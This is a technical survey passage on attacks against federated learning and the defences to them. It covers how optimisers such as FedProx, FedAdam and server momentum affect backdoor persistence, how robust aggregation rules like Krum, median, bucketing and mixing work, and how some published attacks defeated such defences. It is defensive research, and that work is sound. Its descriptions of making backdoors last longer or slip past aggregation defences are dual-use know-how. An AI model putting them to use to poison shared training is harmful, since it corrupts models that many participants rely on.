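FedProx's proximal term gives no direct protection against an attacker, because each client applies it locally and a malicious client can leave it out. The term shortens honest clients' updates, which lets the server set a tighter limit on update length but also means that honest clients undo an attack more slowly.

In the example with nine honest clients, each client covers 41% of the distance back to the optimum per round under FedAvg and 16% under FedProx with μ = 5. If a tenth client sends an update of length 1 in every round, the model settles 0.27 from the optimum under FedAvg and 0.67 under FedProx. If it attacks only once, the resulting shift falls below 1% of its original size after nine rounds under FedAvg and 26 under FedProx.

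With μ = 5, honest updates are about 40% as long as with FedAvg, so the server can lower its limit by the same factor. The lasting shift then returns to 0.27, the same as with FedAvg, so in this example the penalty adds no protection even with a tighter limit.

FedProx can help if honest clients do unequal amounts of work, because the server's limit on update length must allow the longest honest update. In the earlier example with 10 and 40 local steps, a penalty of η_l μ = 0.1 reduces the longest honest update from 1.6 to 1.2 times the average, so the server could set a somewhat stricter limit relative to the honest clients' ability to recover from an attack.

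In Lyu and colleagues' tests without server defences, the simple attack's success rates against FedAvg and FedProx differed by less than four percentage points. This suggests that the proximal term, at the strength they used, had little effect on the attack.

There is stronger evidence that a backdoor lasts longer when honest clients take smaller steps. Lachnit and Karame (2025), in *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, re-ran A3FL, an attack that adapts its trigger to the model's expected changes. The original A3FL experiments had sharply reduced the honest clients' step size just as the attack began. With a constant step size of 0.02, backdoor accuracy after the attack was about 42% lower, and it stayed above 50% for up to 79% fewer rounds. Ordinary accuracy was up to 9.7% lower.

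Lachnit and Karame also tuned other settings of the honest clients, which shortened the lifespan of the A3FL backdoor by up to 98.6% and lowered ordinary accuracy by 2.9 points. They used no other defence, and they found improvements against three other attacks. They expect well-tuned training to help partly because an overfitted model memorises triggers more easily. A proximal term might also reduce overfitting, so these results don't show how it affects backdoors.

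The size of the improvement against A3FL is less certain than its direction. Dao and colleagues found that the published A3FL code lets poisoned images have pixel values that no real image could have, and that fixing this error made the attack much weaker.

These experiments matter when a decaying client step size is used to reduce drift. Smaller steps late in training bring the model closer to the optimum, but they may also leave a backdoor in place for longer, at the stage when backdoors already last longest.

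### Server momentum and the server step size

With server momentum, one bad update keeps moving the model in later rounds. Suppose a malicious client contributes b to the average update. Under FedAvgM with β = 0.9 and a server step size of 1, that contribution moves the model by b in the first round, 0.9b in the next, 0.81b in the one after, and so on. If honest clients' updates did not change in response, the total would be 10b.

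Lowering the server step size to 0.1 to compensate for momentum reduces the total to b, as in FedAvg. But only a tenth of the movement happens in the first round, about half within seven rounds and 90% within 22. If the server excludes the malicious client immediately after the attack, the remaining 90% of the effect will still occur unless the server also corrects or resets its momentum.

If every client takes part and the model settles under a persistent attack, it settles at the same point with or without momentum, because the average update must be zero there. In the example with an update of length 1 in every round, that point is still 0.27 from the optimum.

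The server step size affects attacks even without momentum. A smaller step reduces the immediate effect of a malicious update, so an attacker needs a larger update to replace the model. A smaller step also slows recovery from the attack. With a server step size of 0.1, the honest clients in the example undo about 4% of the shift per round instead of 41%, and need 17 rounds to halve it. Dao and colleagues note that published studies use different server step sizes, which makes their attack results hard to compare.

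### FedAdam and rarely updated parameters

Adaptive server optimisers can weaken the protection that a limit on update length provides. If honest clients rarely change a parameter, FedAdam's measure of that parameter's past updates, v, is small, so even a small malicious update produces a large step.

The table compares average updates of 0.1 and 0.01 to one parameter. The smaller update is what would result if a limit cut the malicious contribution to a tenth. The settings are β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, with m starting at zero. v starts at ε² for a parameter that honest clients leave untouched, and at 0.0001 for one whose honest updates are typically 0.01.

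| | Step after an update of 0.1 | Step after an update of 0.01 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.1 | 0.01 | 10 times |
| FedAdam, honest updates typically 0.01 | 0.66 η_g | 0.09 η_g | 7.3 times |
| FedAdam, no honest updates | 0.90 η_g | 0.41 η_g | 2.2 times |

Under FedAdam, shortening a malicious update to a tenth of its length only about halves its effect on an untouched parameter. With η_g = 0.01 and no further updates, an update of 0.1 moves the parameter by about 0.094 in total, and an update of 0.01 moves it by about 0.043, including the movement that momentum adds in later rounds. FedAvg would move it by 0.1 and 0.01. FedAdam therefore gives the attacker no advantage with the longer update but makes the shorter one about four times as effective.

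FedYogi takes almost the same first steps as FedAdam here, because it also raises v by 1% of the squared update. FedAdagrad raises v by the full squared update, so its first steps are smaller, at 0.099 η_g for the original malicious update and 0.090 η_g for the shortened one. Shortening the update therefore barely reduces its effect on the first step.

The parameters at risk include those of rare words, where adaptive methods are most useful. Backdoors with rare trigger words already last longer under FedAvg than those with common ones. FedAdam could also make them easier to insert, although this is a prediction from the update rule, not a measured result.

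A larger ε reduces the risk. With ε = 0.1 and v again starting at ε², the two steps are 0.05 η_g and 0.005 η_g, so the limit again reduces the attack tenfold. But with this ε, FedAdam behaves much like ordinary momentum for updates of this size and loses most of its advantage on rare words. An operator who relies on a limit should therefore choose ε and the limit together and test the combination on rare inputs.

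### Optimiser state from the clients

Methods that share the clients' optimiser state give a malicious client another value to falsify. FedAdamW's server averages the clients' reports of v, the squared gradient size that sets their step sizes, and sends the average to the next round's clients. If nine of ten clients report 1 for a block of parameters and the tenth reports 10,000, the average is about 1,000, and honest clients start the next round with steps about 32 times too short for that block.

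A report of zero would do much less harm, since the average would fall only to 0.9 and the steps would grow by about 5%. An attacker can therefore slow honest training far more easily than speed it up. Slower honest training would also help an existing backdoor last longer.

FedAdamW and FedMuon also mix the previous round's average direction into every honest local step, so part of a malicious contribution returns in later rounds. If half of it returns in the next round, a quarter in the one after, and so on, the total is about twice the original. Server momentum with β = 0.5 would have the same effect, but here the extra movement is in the honest clients' updates, so a server that inspects updates for signs of an attack would see part of the malicious direction in all of them.

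## Aggregating safely when honest clients disagree

A server can limit the damage a malicious client does by using robust aggregation, which replaces the average with a rule that gives less influence to unusual updates. This works well if honest clients send similar updates, but with non-IID data it can also suppress updates from honest clients whose data are unusual.

### Four aggregation rules

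A Byzantine client is one that may send the server anything. Suppose S clients take part in a round and the server is designed to tolerate b Byzantine ones.

- Norm clipping replaces each update Δ_i with Δ_i / max(1, ‖Δ_i‖/M) and then averages, so that no update is longer than M. It assumes that most honest updates are shorter than M.
- The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each parameter separately. It assumes that more than half of the clients are honest.
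- The trimmed mean drops the largest and smallest values of each parameter, a fraction β at each end, and averages the rest. It assumes that β is at least the malicious share.
- Krum adds up the squared distances from each update to its S − b − 2 nearest neighbours and adopts the update with the smallest total. It needs S to be larger than 2b + 2.

Krum leaves distant updates out of each update's distance total because two malicious clients could otherwise control the result. One could send an update so distant that it shifts the centre of the whole group, and the other could send exactly that centre, which would have the smallest total and be selected. Multi-Krum averages several of the updates with the smallest totals.

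The original guarantees for the last three rules assume that honest clients draw their data from the same distribution. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) makes this assumption for the median and the trimmed mean, and *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) makes it for Krum. The table applies each rule to one parameter and five clients, with M = 4, b = 1 and one value trimmed at each end.

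| Rule | All honest: 0, 0, 0, 0, 10 | One malicious: 0, 0, 0, 10, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the honest updates | 2 | 2.5 |
| Plain mean | 2 | 202 |
| Norm clipping | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Median | 0 | 0 |
| Trimmed mean | 0 | 3.3 |
| Krum | 0 | 0 |

Every rule except the plain mean withstands the attack. But when nobody attacks, the median, the trimmed mean and Krum all discard the honest client's value of 10.

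Large models cause a further problem for rules that treat each parameter separately. *SpectralKrum* (2025) points out that an attacker can make a change that is small in every parameter but large in total. For example, a shift of 0.001 in each of a million parameters has a Euclidean length of 1. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), the error of the median and the trimmed mean can grow with the square root of the number of parameters if we assume only that honest gradients have limited variance in every direction.

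### The cost when nobody attacks

The median excludes the same client throughout training. Suppose five hospitals have losses of curvature 1, four with a minimum at 0 and one with a minimum at 10. The average loss has its minimum at 2, but median aggregation settles the model at 0, the same result as training without the fifth hospital.

In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) measured this loss of accuracy on handwritten digits. They divided the digits among 20 honest clients by label and made each digit rarer than the one before. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, Krum 89.9% and the median 80.4%. Accuracy below 90% meant the model had learned only the two or three most common digits. On IID data, all the rules reached at least 97.7%.

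The same paper introduces an attack called mimic, in which the malicious clients copy one honest client. No filter can recognise their updates, because they look like honest ones, but they give the copied client several times its normal weight. With 5 of 25 clients malicious and non-IID data, plain averaging, which has no defence, reached 92.7% accuracy, while Krum reached only 37.3%.

In *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning*, Yang, Shi and Li (2025) proved lower bounds on the error that robust rules make when every client is honest. Setting b too high loses accuracy for protection that may never be needed, but setting it too low may leave the system unprotected. In the trimmed mean, for example, removing one more value from each end can exclude another hospital with unusual data.

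### An error that no rule can remove

The updates 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10 have at least two explanations. If the client that sent 10 is malicious, the honest average is 0. If one of the clients that sent 0 is malicious, the honest average is 2.5. The server receives the same five numbers either way, so its estimate of the honest average will be off by at least 1.25 in one of the two cases.

Karimireddy and colleagues turn this argument into a general limit. Let φ be the fraction of malicious clients and ζ² the largest average squared distance between the honest clients' gradients and their mean. For any training algorithm, there are client losses for which the expected squared gradient of the honest clients' average loss remains at least of the order of

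φζ².

More rounds, more accurate gradients and a better aggregation rule cannot remove this error. In the five-client example, φ is 0.2 and the honest values 0, 0, 0 and 10 have a variance of 18.75, so φζ² is 3.75. The unavoidable squared error calculated above, 1.25² = 1.56, is of the same order.

The limit depends on how much honest clients' gradients disagree where training ends. If all honest clients share a minimum, as they may when a model is large enough to fit everyone's data, their gradients shrink to zero as training approaches it, and an attack becomes easier to distinguish. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can then reach the minimum despite the attack, but only under a strict condition. With 10% malicious clients and the rule's constant set to 1, honest gradients can differ from their mean by at most about 41% of the mean's length.

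Disagreement also lowers the share of malicious clients that any method can tolerate. With IID data the limit is one half. *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) shows that the limit is lower when differences between clients' gradients can grow with the size of the shared gradient, as happens even in ordinary linear regression.

### Bucketing, mixing and client momentum

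Much of the harm described above comes from the aggregation rule. Three techniques bring the error closer to the unavoidable minimum by making the updates more alike before the server applies a rule such as the median.

Bucketing divides the updates at random into groups of s, averages each group, then applies the robust rule to those averages. Suppose 11 clients send 1 and 10 send −1. The mean is about 0.05, but the median is 1. After bucketing in pairs, about half of the pairs contain one of each and average to 0, so the median is usually 0. However, one malicious client corrupts its whole group's average, so the malicious share can grow by a factor of s. Karimireddy and colleagues found that groups of two were enough. The table gives their accuracies on non-IID digits.

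| Rule | No attacker | No attacker, bucketing | Mimic attack | Mimic attack, bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 98.8% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4% | 95.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. Centred clipping limits each update's distance from a guess at the average rather than from zero. It did well even without bucketing, and Karimireddy and colleagues recommend it for practical use, but it needs a suitable clipping radius and its guarantee holds only if at most 10% of clients are malicious.

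In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023) argue that random groups make the worst case worse, because an unlucky division can spread the malicious clients over many groups. Their alternative, nearest-neighbour mixing, replaces each update with the average of its S − b nearest updates, including itself. With the 21 clients above and b = 5, each update of 1 becomes 0.375 and each update of −1 becomes −0.25, so the median falls from 1 to 0.375. They prove that mixing followed by any of the standard rules achieves an error of order φζ² without relying on chance, as long as the malicious share stays clearly below one half.

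The experiment tested mixing on handwritten digits with 17 clients, four of them malicious, and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1. The table shows each rule's lowest accuracy across five attacks. Without an attack, plain averaging reached 98.0%.

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
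| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

Mixing gave the highest worst-case accuracy with every aggregation rule, but that worst case was still a loss of about 20 points on an easy task. Mixing was not always best against individual attacks. Under one of the five, the geometric median reached 92.0% alone and 81.3% with mixing. These figures are the highest accuracies at any point in training, which makes unstable runs look better than they were. Clients also sent an update after every gradient instead of training locally.

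Neither mixing nor bucketing preserves the influence of a single unusual client. With the updates 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10 and b = 1, mixing turns the 10 into 2.5 and leaves the others at 0, so the median is still 0. Bucketing in pairs also gives 0. A server that has to allow for one malicious client in five cannot rely on an update that only one client supports, because that client may be the malicious one.

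Client momentum reduces minibatch noise. Each client sends a running average of its gradients, m_i ← βm_i + (1 − β)g_i, instead of the latest gradient. With β = 0.9, this averages over about ten gradients. Some attacks add a small push in the same direction every round, which is harder to hide when the honest updates are less noisy. Momentum doesn't remove the variation caused by differences between clients' data, so both papers combine it with bucketing or mixing. It also requires clients to return often and keep a vector between rounds, so it suits hospitals better than phones.

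### Local steps and client sampling

Most of this theory assumes that every client takes part in every round and takes one local step. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, analyse FedAvg with a robust rule in place of the average, including several local steps and client sampling. The error that remains after long training is of the order of

κ(σ²/K + ζ²),

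where σ² is the variance of minibatch gradients and κ, the robustness coefficient, is the rule's worst squared error divided by the variance of the honest updates. More local steps reduce the noise, because each update then averages K gradients, as client momentum does over several rounds.

This benefit requires a client step size proportional to 1/K. With a fixed step size, more local steps let the honest clients drift further apart, and an attacker can do more damage. In the example with curvatures 1 and 5, one step of size 0.1 from the optimum leaves the two clients' updates 0.17 apart, five such steps leave them 0.50 apart, and five steps of size 0.02 leave them 0.15 apart. When Allouah and colleagues reduced the step size this way while raising K from 5 to 35, accuracy under the stronger attacks improved on both handwriting and CIFAR-10.

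Sampling creates a different danger, because a minority of all clients can be a majority of one sample. If 10% of a large population is malicious and the server samples ten clients per round, at least half the sample is malicious in about 0.16% of rounds. Over 1,000 rounds, this happens 1.6 times on average, and the chance of it happening at least once is about 80%. With 20 clients per round, that chance falls to about 0.7%.

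Many aggregation rules fail before half of the updates are malicious. With ten updates, Krum can tolerate at most three malicious clients, but a sample contains four or more in 1.3% of rounds. A trimmed mean that drops two values at each end can tolerate at most two, and a sample contains three or more in 7% of rounds. Clipping the updates before aggregating them limits how far the model can move, even in these rounds.

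Allouah and colleagues give a formula for the smallest number of clients a server can safely sample each round. With 15 malicious clients among 150 and 500 rounds of training, the server needs to sample 26 clients per round to be 99% sure that malicious ones never reach a majority, and the aggregation rule should tolerate 11 malicious clients in each sample. When they made 30 of the 150 clients malicious, training failed with fewer than 30 clients per round. The formula gives 57 for that case, so it is cautious. Larger samples also reduce the remaining error, up to a point. With 1,000 clients, 20% of them malicious, sampling more than about 200 per round brings little further gain.

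### The order of steps for a corrected method

For SCAFFOLD, FedNova and adaptive server optimisers, the update rules suggest the following order of steps on the server.

1. Bound the reported numbers. The server caps each client's claimed dataset size and number of local steps. With FedNova, it also divides each update by the number of steps now, before any clipping.
2. Clip each kind of report separately. SCAFFOLD's model updates and control variate changes each need their own limit, and so does any optimiser state that clients send.
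3. Aggregate robustly, with bucketing or mixing if the clients' data differ. If the rule rejects a client's model update, the server should also reject its control variate change.
4. Apply the server optimiser to the result. Momentum and adaptive step sizes then build up only from values that the earlier steps have limited.

SCAFFOLD needs the server's c to stay equal to the mean of the clients' control variates, and this order does not ensure that. If five hospitals report changes of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, their mean rises by 2, but a server that uses the median leaves c unchanged. Every honest local step is then wrong by 2 until the hospitals reset their control variates. Clipping causes the same mismatch unless the client also stores the clipped value. Regular resets would limit the damage but would make a few rounds slower.

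Researchers have tested some of these steps. In the test with a client that claimed ten million examples, capping counts worked with both the median and the trimmed mean. Many studies have tested clipping model updates. *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) reports that clipping to a fixed limit before applying a robust rule helps against some attacks but is useless or even harmful against others. It proposes a limit that adapts during training. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) combines clipping, privacy noise and a trimmed mean, but tests them against only one simple attack, in which 5 of 20 clients reverse and double their updates.

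Nobody appears to have tested clipping control variates separately, or applying a robust aggregation rule before FedAdam. The evidence on SCAFFOLD is discouraging, because Han and colleagues report that their backdoor remained highly effective against four defences used together.

*Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning*, by Gupta, Honsell and colleagues, reports that simply adding compression to a robust rule can severely weaken the rule, because compression error makes honest updates less alike.

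### What remains possible under secure aggregation

Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server. The median, the trimmed mean, Krum and mixing all need those updates, so the server cannot apply these methods in the usual way. The server cannot clip individual updates either, and a malicious client will not clip its own.

One possible compromise is bucketing, in which the server learns only the sum of each small group's updates and applies a robust rule to these sums. Larger groups give clients more privacy but are more likely to include a malicious client. If 10% of clients are malicious, 27% of groups of three contain at least one, compared with 65% of groups of ten. A median across groups of ten is then unreliable because there is no honest majority. Groups small enough to be safe hide each client among only a few others.

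A client can instead prove that its update is within the limit without revealing the update. Sun and colleagues note that existing cryptographic range proofs can guarantee this in principle, but in 2019 making them efficient enough in computation and communication was still a research problem. Such a proof would make norm clipping possible again, but not the median or Krum.

Stronger proofs or trusted hardware could show that a client's update came from real training, leaving an attacker able only to poison the training data. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* finds that arbitrary updates can harm a model's performance on new data more than poisoned data can. Google's enclave-based keyboard training presumably has some of this protection already, because phones supply data rather than updates.

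Differential privacy works with secure aggregation if clients clip their updates honestly or prove that they did, because the noise can be added to the sum. It also gives some protection against attackers. If the guarantee covers whole clients with a privacy parameter of 1, one client can change the probability of any training outcome by a factor of at most e (about 2.7), apart from a small allowance. For eight cooperating clients, the limit rises to e⁸ (about 3,000), which is too high to be useful.

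Strong protection reduced ordinary accuracy in these experiments. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that a backdoor still worked when the attacker controlled 50 of the 1,000 clients in a round. Tighter clipping and more noise stopped it, but greatly reduced accuracy. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* also tested noise that each client adds itself. In one setting, this cut a backdoor's success rate to 10%, compared with 14% for clipping and a little noise on the server, but ordinary accuracy fell to 67%. The server noise kept accuracy high, but there was too little of it to give clients reasonable privacy.

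### Attacks that defeated published defences

Most defences target particular attacks, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows the defence can get around it. Honest updates vary more when clients' data differ, which makes it easier for an attacker to stay within their range. A defence that passed tests on IID data may therefore fail on real clients.

*Stress-Testing Byzantine Defenses under Data Heterogeneity* took two attacks designed for IID data and adjusted their strength to the larger spread of non-IID updates. The adjusted attacks often did more damage than attacks designed for non-IID data, and they made existing defences much less effective. *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) proposes a defence in which the server chooses among several existing methods as training proceeds. It also presents a new attack that lowered accuracy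 by 8% to 10% more than the best earlier attacks, and concludes that operators should not regard existing defences as secure.

Research in 2025 and 2026 has improved the theory more than the practical choice of rules. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* still uses Krum, the median, the trimmed mean, centred clipping and bucketing as its main comparisons. Practitioners have long preferred Multi-Krum to Krum, but Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) were the first to prove it robust, in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. For 100 clients with ten malicious, their bounds put the robustness coefficient κ, where lower is better, between 1.2 and 6.6 for Krum and between 0.5 and 2.6 for Multi-Krum averaging 90 updates, while no rule can achieve a κ below 0.125.

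*Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) tested several aggregation rules against six kinds of attack at once, with 25 clients. Every rule lost accuracy when the clients' data differed more, and again when the number of malicious clients rose from 6 to 12. An operator should therefore test a defence on data as uneven as the real clients', both against an attacker who knows the rule and with no attacker. The test with no attacker should record accuracy for each client, because poor accuracy for a client whose updates the rule excluded may barely change the average.
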